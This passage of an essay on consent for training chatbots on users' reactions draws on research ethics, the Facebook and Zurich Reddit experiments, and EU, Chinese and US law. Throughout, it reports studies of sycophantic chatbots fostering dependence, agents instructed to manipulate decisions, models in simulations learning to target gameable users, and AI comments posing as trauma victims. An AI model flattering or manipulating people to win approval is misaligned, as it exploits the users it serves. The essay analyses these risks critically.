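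These figures don't show that disempowerment caused the higher ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same people would have rated a different reply, and users who seek firm instructions may be more grateful for any answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* by assigning people at random. In one of their two experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

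AI systems with worse aims can also influence people. In a trial with 233 participants, Sabour, Liu and colleagues found that AI agents instructed to manipulate people could sway their financial and emotional decisions (*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 2025). *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a finding by Shen and colleagues that agents with hidden incentives changed people's beliefs, at least in the short term, during everyday conversations about advice. Researchers gave the agents their aims in both studies, so the results are evidence that manipulation works on people, but not that training on people's reactions produces manipulation.

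So real users sometimes reward answers that are bad for them. But none of these studies trained a model on real users' reactions and checked whether it singled out gameable users, so the 2% result has been shown only in simulations.

### The argument for separate consent

The evidence supports an argument that doesn't depend on anyone being mistaken about the training:

1. Training on reactions makes a system more likely to do whatever produces those reactions.
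2. In some settings, one way to produce them is to set back people's aims or bypass their judgment, and training can find such ways without anyone intending it.
3. A company that trains on a user's reactions in these settings has her supply the means by which the system may come to influence her, or someone like her, in such ways.
4. Nobody may have a person supply such means without her permission.
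5. Agreeing to chat or play does not give this permission.

The company therefore needs the user's separate consent to train on her reactions in these settings. The argument is much stronger for advice and companionship than for code suggestions, because its second step is far more plausible in those two cases.

The third step refers to "someone like her" because the people who supply the reactions and the people whom the system influences may differ. The training of Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary drew on the choices of 484 people, and the 157 players it steered towards a square were not among them. Likewise, the woman's heart may help a chatbot learn how to please other anxious job applicants.

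The fourth step is the central moral claim in the argument and the easiest to doubt. Suppose a casino invites people to try a new slot machine for free, films their faces, and uses the films to work out which near misses keep them playing. A visitor who later loses her savings at the machine can complain about the machine, but she also seems to have a complaint that the casino used her excitement to build it. A visitor who never gambles again could make the second complaint too, because it is about helping to design a machine for getting people to lose money without having agreed to, rather than about her own money or privacy.

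When a company collects users' reactions to train a chatbot, nobody knows whether the chatbot will manipulate people, so the company is asking users to contribute to something that may manipulate them. A critic could object that consent is irrelevant, because the company shouldn't release a manipulative chatbot whatever its users agreed to, and if the chatbot isn't manipulative, they had nothing to consent to. But users take the risk before anyone knows the outcome, like volunteers who try a drug that may have side effects. The doctor must stop the trial if the drug proves poisonous, but still needs the volunteers' permission to start it. Whether users can validly accept such a risk is a separate question, but one user certainly can't accept it for others.

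### Sellers and teachers

Salespeople and teachers constantly adjust to people's reactions without asking permission. A shopkeeper, for example, repeats the jokes his customers enjoy. A critic may say that if this is innocent, so is a chatbot that learns what people like.

The objection is right that adapting to reactions is not wrong in itself. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises. It would be useless if it didn't influence what students believe, and a person could meaningfully ask a system to influence her to learn more mathematics. The system optimizes for learning, which is what the student wants.

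But that example works because the target is learning, not approval. A piano teacher whose pay depends on how much her pupils enjoy each lesson has a reason to stop correcting their fingering, even if she is conscientious. Over several years, the pupils who most dislike correction will probably get the least of it, so their parents would want to know how the school pays her.

Selling is a closer parallel, since a trader aims to make a sale, not to serve the customer's interests. Customers know this and discount what he says about his products. People who ask a chatbot about a letter or a marriage want advice, and may not discount its praise in the same way. A salesman who posed as an independent adviser would wrong his customers even if he never lied about the product. So the comparison with selling supports training on people's reactions when they can recognize a sales pitch, but it is much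 weaker when they think the system is on their side.

### Poker, chess and matchmaking

Games raise a harder objection, because players accept opponents who exploit them. A poker player knows that the others will watch for signs that she is bluffing, lie to her about their cards, and take her money if they can. A chess player accepts that her opponent will steer her into the positions she plays worst. By agreeing to play, both consent to having their aims set back, and neither signs a separate form. If joining a game is enough for consent, perhaps opening a chatbot is enough to consent to being optimized against.

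They have accepted less than it seems. The poker player agrees to lose chips to opponents who play by the rules. An opponent may bluff, but he may not mark the cards or keep refilling her glass so that she misjudges her hand. She also knows that he is her opponent, and she can use the same methods against him. A chat has no comparable rules about how the system may win approval, and the user's losses can include a job or a friend. Like the chess player whose eye movements the organizers tracked, the poker player could also object if a poker website used a record of her hands to train a bot against her.

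Online games also use matchmaking systems to decide who plays whom. These systems usually pair players of similar skill to make matches fair. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) describes a method, designed for games published by Electronic Arts, that instead pairs players to keep them playing. The method predicts how likely each player is to stop playing after a given match, adds the two players' risks for every possible pair, and chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total.

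Their data show why this can conflict with fairness. In one popular game, about 2.7% of players who had lost two matches and then won the third stopped playing for at least a week, compared with 5.1% of those who had lost all three. Among players who had won two, 3.7% stopped after winning again and 4.9% after losing. Suppose the system pairs someone who has just lost twice with someone who has just won twice:

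| Result of the match | Risk for the player on a losing streak | Risk for the player on a winning streak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The losing streak ends | 2.7% | 4.9% | 7.6% |
| Both streaks continue | 5.1% | 3.7% | 8.8% |

On these figures, the system does best by matching a player on a winning streak with an opponent who has been losing but will probably beat her. She may blame her defeat on bad luck or tiredness. Her opponent played within the rules, but the system chose him to keep people playing.

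In simulations based on 36.9 million real matches, the method kept an average of 0.7% more players in the game after each round than pairing by skill did, for pools of 200 to 500 players. Pairing by skill did better in a pool of 100. The study doesn't show that Electronic Arts ever used the method on players, or that it would be bad for them. Someone on a losing streak might be glad to get an easier match. But Chen and colleagues note that the same method could maximize spending instead, and a player who would have been happier to stop has reason to object even when the goal is only to keep her playing. Agreeing to play against opponents who try to beat her doesn't mean she agreed to a matchmaker that uses her past reactions to decide when she should lose.

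### Other rewards and small contributions

Companies rarely train on users' approval alone. Meta, for example, combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. A critic may say that if those rewards keep the system from learning, in practice, to win approval by harmful means, the second step of the argument fails.

Sharma and colleagues found some evidence for this when they tested a standard reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce up to 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. Selecting more strongly for answers the reward model scored highly did not much change the share that were disempowering. A company that relies mainly on such a model would avoid most of the pull towards disempowering answers that raw thumbs-up data seem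 to create.

But a reward that is neutral about disempowering answers can't counteract another reward that favours them. The restraint also depends on how the company weights its rewards, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update, and on whether the judges notice subtle steering, which the vetoes in the booking experiment often failed to catch. Other rewards therefore reduce the risk, and a company that can show they work asks its users to accept less of it. They don't remove the risk where neither the user nor the judge can easily tell good advice from answers that merely please the user.

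Each user contributes very little to training. This did not answer the complaint about informational autonomy, but it is a more serious problem for the third step. It is an exaggeration to say that the woman with the cover letter gave the chatbot its means of influencing her. Targeting increases her share, but not enough to matter. If 20,000 of a million users are gameable, each supplies about one part in 20,000 of what the model learns about people like her.

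The argument has to be about what users supply together. As with the museum's buttons, the company collects reactions for their combined effect, so each user can ask how it plans to use them together. This reply works only if each user has some claim over her own reaction.

The objection does not hold when a system learns from one person. If a personal assistant learns only from its owner, treating each message she sends as a grade on its previous reply, she supplies all of the training signal, and any weakness it learns to exploit is hers. Williams and colleagues expect the effects they found to be worse in models that adapt to individual users.

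## Whether training on users makes them research subjects

A patient who agrees to take medicine for high blood pressure has not agreed to join a drug trial. Her doctor would normally have to ask her again, even if the trial used drugs he might have prescribed anyway. In ordinary treatment she can assume he is choosing what is best for her, but a trial may assign her a drug by chance to learn something that helps other people. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says taking part in a study means "providing a service", so researchers must tell people about even low risks.

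A chatbot user may be in a similar position. She assumes the reply is meant to help her, while the company may also be using her to find out which replies people like. If that makes her a research subject, the company has a well-established reason to ask for her consent to it separately.

### The American definition

In the United States, regulations known as the Common Rule govern much research on people. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher does at least one of the following:

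- obtains information through intervention or interaction with her, and uses, studies or analyzes it;
- obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates identifiable private information.

Interventions include changing a person's environment for research purposes, and interactions include communicating with her. Private information is identifiable if the researcher knows or can readily find out whose it is. Either condition is enough, so a company that removes names from its chat logs has addressed only the condition about identifiable private information.

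The first condition fits some kinds of training better than others. If a company varies its chatbot's replies partly to find out which ones work, it is changing what users see to learn from them, which looks like an intervention. If the chatbot just answers and the company later trains on the logs, the case is closer to research on old medical records. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) explains that the purpose of those medical encounters was care, so ethics review concentrates on whether the records contain identifiable private information. Meta did both in its Love Reactions study, first training on past conversations and then testing the new versions on randomly assigned users.

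It is less clear that training produces generalizable knowledge. A company usually trains on users to improve its product, which resembles what medicine calls quality improvement. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that testing minor changes to usual care may count as quality improvement, and that random assignment alone may not make something research. But a reward model's predictions are generalizations about people, even though they come from numbers in a model rather than a journal article.

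When a company publishes its results, as Meta did, it is much harder to deny that it was doing research. A company that keeps its findings secret therefore has a better claim to fall outside the definition of research, even though its users have gone through the same thing.

### Information about a person or only from her

The words "about whom" also matter. Kaushik and colleagues apply them to crowdworkers, whom researchers hire online for short tasks such as marking the nouns and verbs in a text. The workers' labels are about the text, so Kaushik and colleagues regard the workers as extra members of the research team. Researchers often do the same labelling themselves, and nobody considers them subjects of their own research. If supplying information were enough to make someone a subject, everyone who works in a laboratory would be one.

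They classify other crowdwork as research on human subjects. In one study, workers recommended films to each other in conversation. The researchers analyzed which strategies succeeded and used the results to train dialogue systems.

A paid rater who judges whether an answer is correct resembles the workers who mark nouns, while a user who taps a heart is closer to the people who discussed films. An engineer could replace a worker who marks nouns, but he couldn't stand in for the woman who was pleased by what the chatbot said about her cover letter, because her pleasure is what the company wants to predict. A programmer who accepts a suggestion falls between the two, because accepting it is evidence both that the code was right and that this programmer wanted it.

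| Activity | Intervention or interaction | Information about the person | Generalizable knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paid rater checks answers for errors | Yes | No, only from her | Sometimes |
| A coding tool varies its suggestions and learns from keypresses | Probably | Partly | Doubtful |
| A company trains on old chat logs and hearts | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |
| A company assigns users to chatbot versions and publishes how they reacted | Yes | Yes | Yes |

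Kaushik and colleagues also describe a loophole. One team can collect crowdworkers' answers and release them without names, and a second team can then use those answers to study the workers. The first team hasn't analyzed anything about the workers and the second has never interacted with them, so the two teams might not need approval from an institutional review board, the committee that checks research on people. A single team that did all of this would need approval. Kaushik and colleagues propose closing the loophole by counting the release of such data as one of the activities that make someone a research subject.

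Even if training on users clearly made them research subjects, that wouldn't show that American law requires a company to ask for their consent. The Common Rule applies only to institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow it, and it sometimes lets researchers proceed without consent when the risk is minimal. One exemption from full review, for harmless behavioural interventions, does require subjects to agree in advance, and Kaushik and colleagues stress that a board, not the researchers, must certify the exemption. The Common Rule is more useful here as a guide to when people have thought consent should be asked for separately.

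### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts, of 689,003 people. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) wanted to know whether emotions spread between people who only read one another's posts. Software left out some posts containing positive words for one group and some containing negative words for another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of a given viewing, depending on the user. Two comparison groups had a similar share of posts left out at random.

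People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own updates, and about four more negative words per ten thousand. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect. These differences are tiny. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, positive words fell by 0.02 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person from that group would be less positive than one from its comparison group about 50.6% of the time. Kramer and colleagues wrote that even their smallest effect, 0.001 standard deviations, would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013.

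None of the users knew about the experiment. Kramer and colleagues argued that everyone had accepted Facebook's Data Use Policy when opening an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". They also argued that the study complied with the policy because software had counted the words and no researcher had seen the text. Using software addresses the worry about who reads people's posts, but Facebook had also changed what people saw. Someone who accepts a data policy has hardly agreed to let Facebook hold back her friends' happy news to see how she reacts.

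Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, soon added a warning, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, to the article. He accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, but was concerned that it might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, had not reviewed the study as research on people because Facebook ran the experiment for its own purposes. The university's rules did not cover the company's part of the work, much as in the loophole that Kaushik and colleagues describe.

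Hancock later sorted through his hate mail. According to CIO's *Algorithms and experiments make strange bedfellows at SXSW*, some people objected to the manipulation of their feed, although an algorithm had always chosen what it contained. Hancock thought the biggest problem was that Facebook had violated their expectation that "platforms don't experiment on people". He also said that minimal-risk experiments don't always require consent. The tiny effects support him for the average user, but an average could hide a larger effect on someone already depressed.

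The point about algorithms also applies to chatbots. A user can't complain merely that the company influenced the reply she saw, since the company's model writes every reply. Any complaint must be about why she received that reply or what the company did with her reaction.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Facebook's users had at least agreed to use Facebook, but between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers experimented on people who had not agreed to deal with an AI system at all. According to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*, the researchers used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posed as people including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives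 Matter.

In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers defend the study by saying that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views, that a human checked every comment for harm, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologized. Their first defence concerns the scope of the members' consent. Members had agreed to let strangers try to change their minds, but they expected those strangers to be people and had no reason to expect invented life stories.

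iAfrica reports that a draft of the results suggested the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The researchers' instructions to the AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. If that report is right, the researchers knew they should have obtained this consent before they began.

The university told 404 Media that an ethics committee had warned the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but that the committee's advice was not legally binding (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

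Most of what was wrong in the Zurich case doesn't apply to ordinary chatbots, whose users know they are talking to an AI system, but one distinction the moderators drew is still relevant. They told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who ask first, and that this team had been "actively manipulating members" of the forum instead of just observing data. They contrasted the team with OpenAI, which had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. By the same reasoning, a company more clearly needs permission if it varies its replies to see how people respond than if it studies replies it would have given anyway.

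### Systems that run their own experiments

In both of these experiments, people decided in advance what to try, but software can now make that decision. Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, call this autonomous experimentation. They argue that it carries its own risks, and that these had received too little attention even though companies were already trying it on a massive scale.

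The title refers to a choice that any such system faces. It can exploit, by doing what has worked best so far, or explore, by trying something else in case that works better. Suppose a chatbot can answer questions about cover letters in two styles. It estimates that the first satisfies 30% of people and the second 25%. If it always used the first, it might never find out if the second estimate was too low, so it gives the second style to one person in ten. With 50,000 such questions a day, 5,000 people receive the style it rates lower. If the estimates are right, 250 fewer of them are satisfied than if they had all received the first style.

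That matters little if it leads to better answers about cover letters, but it could be serious if people were asking whether to stop taking a medicine. Bird and colleagues assess these systems by three principles from research ethics: respect for persons, which they interpret as protecting users' autonomy; beneficence, or minimizing the risk to users; and justice, or distributing that risk fairly. A system that explores most where it is least certain may distribute risk unfairly, because it will tend to experiment most on people with unusual questions, having seen few others like them.

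Bird and colleagues also raise the possibility that some of the usual safeguards are hard to apply to autonomous experiments. A review board normally reads a plan that lists what the researchers will do to people, but nobody can write that list if the system invents its own variations. Researchers who can't tell people beforehand sometimes explain the experiment to them when it ends, which *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends when advance disclosure would spoil a test of something deceptive or manipulative. This isn't possible with a system that learns continuously, because the experiment never ends.

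Not all training on live reactions involves exploration of this kind. Language models already vary their answers because they sample words partly at random, and a user who gets one ordinary answer instead of another usually loses nothing. Cursor's Tab feature learns from variations in its suggestions, but a programmer who dislikes a suggestion can keep typing. For such tools, the comparison with a medical trial is a good reason for users to want to know about the training, but a weak reason to demand protection from it.

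### Whether people simply dislike experiments

The research analogy may also owe some of its appeal to a prejudice against experiments. People object when companies experiment on them, yet every company changes its product without knowing what the change will do. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) found that people often accept giving everyone either of two policies but object to testing which works better.

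In their first study, Meyer and colleagues asked people to rate a hospital director's attempt to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some read that he prints the precautions on every doctor's badge, some that he puts up posters, and some that he randomly assigns patients to one or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badge averaged 3.93, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, they found similar patterns in most of the areas they tested, and also among doctors and other healthcare workers.

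In the four experiments for which the researchers analyzed participants' comments, 18% of the people who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told those affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made this complaint, although the director hadn't asked anyone in that case either. Meyer and colleagues find this inconsistent, since a patient in the test receives a reminder system that would have been acceptable if everyone had it. They also give the example of Pearson Education, which was criticized for testing encouraging messages in its teaching software. The test showed that students who saw no encouragement attempted more problems. Without it, the company might have given everyone the worse version.

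Others doubt that people dislike experiments as such. In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) give the example of a test of two desserts, one with dairy and one with peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to the test, though only 30% object to each dessert. Dietvorst and colleagues reanalyzed seven of the nine scenarios by comparing the test with the policy each person liked least. The test scored 3.48 and the worse policy 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They think the other two scenarios, about the hospital and a doctor choosing drugs, had other flaws. They also think Facebook's experiment was controversial because people objected to what Facebook did to the feed.

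Another team reproduced the original effect but failed to find it consistently in six altered versions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that so many details had changed that the failures show little.

Even if the bias is real, it weakens only some objections to training on users. Suppose a company has written two clear explanations of a tax form and wants to know which confuses fewer people. If giving everyone either one would be acceptable, it is hard to see why a user should be able to veto the comparison. It would be perverse to make the company get users' consent to test the explanations when it could guess which is better and use that one without asking.

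Training on reactions differs because nobody has judged the second policy acceptable. In the hospital, both the badge and the poster exist before the test begins, and the director can show them to anyone who asks. A company that trains a chatbot to get heart reactions doesn't yet know what the chatbot will do to get them. Nobody at Meta wrote a policy of saying goodbye to users who hadn't left, so nobody could have approved it beforehand.

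The aim differs too. The hospital wants fewer infections whichever reminder works better, and the patients' reactions have no bearing on whether that is a good aim. When a company trains a chatbot on hearts, the instruction to earn more of them stays the same, but the aim the chatbot learns under that instruction depends on what its users happened to reward. A person could be happy with the present chatbot, and with any alternative the company showed her, and still reasonably want a say in whether her reactions help to set its aim. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that people can often reasonably insist on consenting before anyone imposes an untested policy on them.

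Their findings do show that calling users guinea pigs is a poor argument. In the comments they analyzed, 24% of people who read about a test complained about "playing with lives" or experimenting, while only one of 791 people made this complaint about an untested policy with the same risks. If people dislike training on their reactions mainly because it sounds like an experiment, their dislike is weak evidence that it wrongs them.

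### Expert review in China

China has begun to require ethics review for some AI development, whether or not it would count as research under a definition like the American one. The requirement comes from trial measures by ten government bodies led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026) reproduces the notice, which is dated March 20, 2026. The ministry issued it on April 2 and the state news agency reported it a day later, so sources give different dates for the measures.

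In China, developers must first have their own committee or an outside service centre review a project. Experts convened by the authorities must then review three kinds of project again: "human-machine fusion systems" (English wording from Zhu, 2026, *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*) that significantly affect people's behaviour, psychological states or health; systems that can mobilize public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems in settings that endanger safety or health.

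It is unclear how many chatbots the first category covers, because "human-machine fusion" could mean something closer to a brain implant than a chat window. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Beijing firm Han Kun, read it broadly in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*. They think that AI systems with human-like personalities may well need expert review, and that companion robots could fall directly into this category because they affect people's emotions. They add that a company can skip the review if its product already needs a registration or licence that depends on meeting ethical requirements.

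The Chinese government has given emotional dependence as one reason for acting. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists it with algorithmic discrimination as an increasingly prominent risk. The pilot ran in selected cities from June 1 to November 30, 2026, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026).

This approach handles the risk of manipulation better than a consent form could. The gameable users in the simulations by Williams and colleagues would be poor judges of whether a chatbot was learning to manipulate them, while experts could examine what it is trained to increase and how it treats people who seem dependent on it. But experts can only judge whether a risk is reasonable, and they can't accept it for someone else. Even if the Zurich committee had found nothing to criticize in the Reddit study, it would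 still have been run without the agreement of the forum's members.

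## What the law requires separate consent for

Some laws on AI training apply because of what the data reveal, such as an illness. Others apply because a company wants to use data for a purpose other than the one it collected them for. A few limit what the training may aim to do, such as make people dependent on a chatbot, and these usually apply whatever the user has agreed to. Almost every consent requirement is of the first two kinds, so a company that must ask before training on a user's chats seldom has to tell her which reactions it wants the training to produce.

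### Rules about the kind of data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to companies that process data about identifiable people in the EU. It requires a company to have one of six legal grounds for processing the data, one of which is the person's consent. Article 9 is stricter about special categories of data, which include data on health, religion, political opinions and sex life. A company may process these only under a short list of exceptions, and the one most likely to fit a commercial chatbot is the user's explicit consent.

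European courts interpret these categories broadly. In the *Lindenapotheke* case (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that an online order for a pharmacy medicine is health data even if the medicine needs no prescription. By that reasoning, a chat in which someone describes her symptoms must be health data too. The heart icon she taps under the reply contains no health information by itself, but a reward model can learn from it only together with the conversation.

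China proposed a much wider rule before settling on one about sensitive data. In December 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services, which imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* includes an English translation. Under Article 15 of the draft, a provider would have needed users' separate consent to train a model on their interaction data, whatever the subject of the chat, unless another law allowed it.

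This would have reversed normal practice. According to Geopolitechs, nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China train on users' data by default and let people opt out, as the national standards allow. Geopolitechs predicted that an opt-in rule would make such data almost impossible to obtain. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (February 2026), Singer and Sheehan called the provision a prime candidate for softening or removal. They argued that almost every Chinese AI company relied on interaction data to keep training its models, and that officials had spent three years simplifying AI rules to avoid damaging the country's competitiveness.

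Five government bodies issued the final measures on April 10, 2026, and the measures took effect on July 15. City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows how the rule changed.

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services within scope | Those that interact emotionally with users | Those that do so on an ongoing basis |
| Data that need separate consent before training | All interaction data | Interaction data that are sensitive personal information |
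| Goals the provider may not adopt | Replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology, inducing addiction or dependence | The same |

China's Personal Information Protection Law defines sensitive personal information, a term the measures leave undefined. It covers information that could easily harm someone's dignity or safety if it were leaked or misused, such as medical details, religious beliefs, bank accounts, movements and anything about a child under 14. The law already generally requires separate consent to use such information, so Article 16 of the final measures adds fairly little beyond making clear that training is a use that needs its own consent.

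The scope also narrowed. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures exclude customer service, answering factual questions, work assistants, education and scientific research, as long as these services involve no ongoing emotional interaction. The measures probably don't cover a chatbot that checks a cover letter, but they may cover one that asks the applicant every evening how the job search is making her feel.

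It is hard to say when a general chatbot falls under the measures. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, who sits on the committee that writes the relevant technical standards. He would count a dialogue as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the system recognizes the user's emotions, the result affects its replies, and it shows a "structured empathetic style". By that test, the measures could cover a chatbot in one conversation but not in another.

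The United States has no general federal privacy law, but some states protect health data in a similar way. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, requires a company to get a consumer's consent before collecting more health data than it needs to provide the service she asked for. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

These rules protect people from having things exposed that they would rather keep private. They do much less for someone who objects that she didn't know what her reactions were for. The woman with the cover letter may have told the chatbot nothing sensitive, in which case none of these rules requires the company to ask her. The rules also have the side effect of making a company examine people's conversations more closely, because it has to sort all of them by subject to find the ones it may not use.

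### Rules about the purpose

The arguments from informational autonomy and from being optimized against call for separate consent, and the GDPR's general rules on consent come much closer to requiring it. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A written request for consent must be kept distinct from other matters, so a training clause buried in the terms of service does not obtain valid consent. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes don't count either. A company with several purposes for the data should let people agree to one and refuse another, which European regulators call granular consent. If the company turns away everyone who refuses training that the service doesn't need, the consent of those who agree may not be freely given.

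Whichever legal ground a company uses, the principle of purpose limitation requires it to collect data for specified purposes and not to use the data later in ways incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, the company has to consider how closely the new purpose is linked to the original one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, what the new use could do to people and what safeguards exist. For example, a shop can use a delivery address to arrange a return, but it can't pass the address to a political party. The German judges in the census case relied on the same idea.

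When the law requires separate consent depends largely on how precisely a company has to describe its purpose. In 2013 an advisory group of European data protection authorities wrote that "improving users' experience" is usually too vague without more detail. "Improving our models" seems no more precise. "Training AI models on your chats and ratings" is more specific, but it could mean training for accuracy or for favorable ratings. The GDPR does not clearly require a company to say which it means.

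### Training without consent

These strict standards for consent matter only if a company relies on consent, and most don't have to. Article 6 of the GDPR also lets a company process ordinary personal data for a legitimate interest of its own, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, explained how this applies to AI in its Opinion 28/2024. A company has to pass three tests:

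- It has a lawful, clearly stated and real interest. Developing a chatbot to assist users can be one.
- It needs the data to pursue that interest, and nothing less intrusive would do.
- The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override its own.

The necessity test is harder for a company to pass than it may look, because the company could instead pay people to rate answers, and they would know they were providing training data. The company's best reply is that paid raters can't tell it what users want. Some evidence supports this, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that users' complaints pointed to problems that models failed to detect. But that finding supports training on complaints more than training on every sign that someone enjoyed a chat.

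In the balancing test, the Board considers, among other things, what people can reasonably expect given their relationship with the company and the kind of service it offers. Mentioning the use in a privacy policy does not by itself show that people expect it. A company can improve its case by removing identifying details, waiting before it trains so that people have time to object, and letting anyone opt out without giving a reason.

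People have more reason to expect a company to learn from a feedback button than from a return visit. A regulator could therefore accept legitimate interest as a legal basis for using thumbs-up data and reject it for some implicit feedback, although the opinion doesn't make that distinction.

If a company needs consent to train on a user's reactions, it can't do so when she does nothing. If it can rely on legitimate interest, she has to object if she doesn't want this, and the law entitles her to object only on grounds relating to her particular situation, though the company may offer a broader right. Her silence doesn't count as consent in either case, so the fact that the training is lawful doesn't establish that she agreed to it.

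### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding an article to the GDPR, then numbered 88c, that would expressly let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI systems. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws.

Member states changed their minds about the article more than once. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* recounts that the EU's data protection authorities accepted the Commission's premise in February 2026 but thought the article unnecessary. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the Council, which represents the member states, opposed it. Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* (2026) reports that a compromise text in May brought back language suggesting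 that AI systems may rely on legitimate interest. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) explains that what survived of the reforms had mostly moved into recitals, the explanatory passages that guide a law's interpretation but are not binding.

On October 21, 2026, the Council agreed on its negotiating position, which restored the article as Article 88bis. The article is still a proposal, and the Council has to negotiate with the European Parliament. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. In early October, the groups in the Parliament were still far apart, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Until the Council and the Parliament agree, the present GDPR applies.

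Commentators disagree about how much the article would change. The campaign group noyb, in *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” for AI companies* (2026), argues that the law would automatically assume that a company's interest in AI prevails, even for decades-old chats. It adds that the safeguards the Council mentions, including the right to object, would apply anyway. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads the text as less drastic. Companies already often rely on legitimate interest for training, and they would still have to weigh it against people's interests, because that weighing is part of the legal ground.

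Cornelißen's reading fits the legal ground better, since the new article refers to that ground rather than replacing it. But noyb has a point about the likely effect. A regulator who thinks a company has failed the balancing test would have to justify that view when the legislature has just named AI training as something the ground can cover. The main practical change for users would be that it is harder to argue that a company should have asked them first.

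The proposal would matter more for sensitive data. Cornelißen explains that health data could remain in training data if they got there incidentally, but a company could not collect them on purpose. A company that found any would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

Another European rule, the ePrivacy Directive, generally requires a company to get consent before storing information on a user's phone or computer or reading information from it, unless a service she has asked for requires this. If a chatbot's web page measures how long she spends on a reply and sends back the figure, the company is arguably reading from her device for a purpose she never requested. The Council would let companies measure their own audiences without consent, but only anonymously, in aggregate and for no other purpose, so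 the exception would not cover training. Oddly, the directive could cover a pause over a reply but not an angry message that the user typed and sent.

### American proposals and old promises

The *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, proposes a rule similar to the one in the abandoned Chinese draft. It would require affirmative consent before a provider trains on an adult's chat log, and would bar training on the chats of anyone the provider knows or should know is under 18. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar sponsored the bill, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that helped write the model for it. They introduced it as H.R. 9619 on July 9, 2026, and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce the same day.

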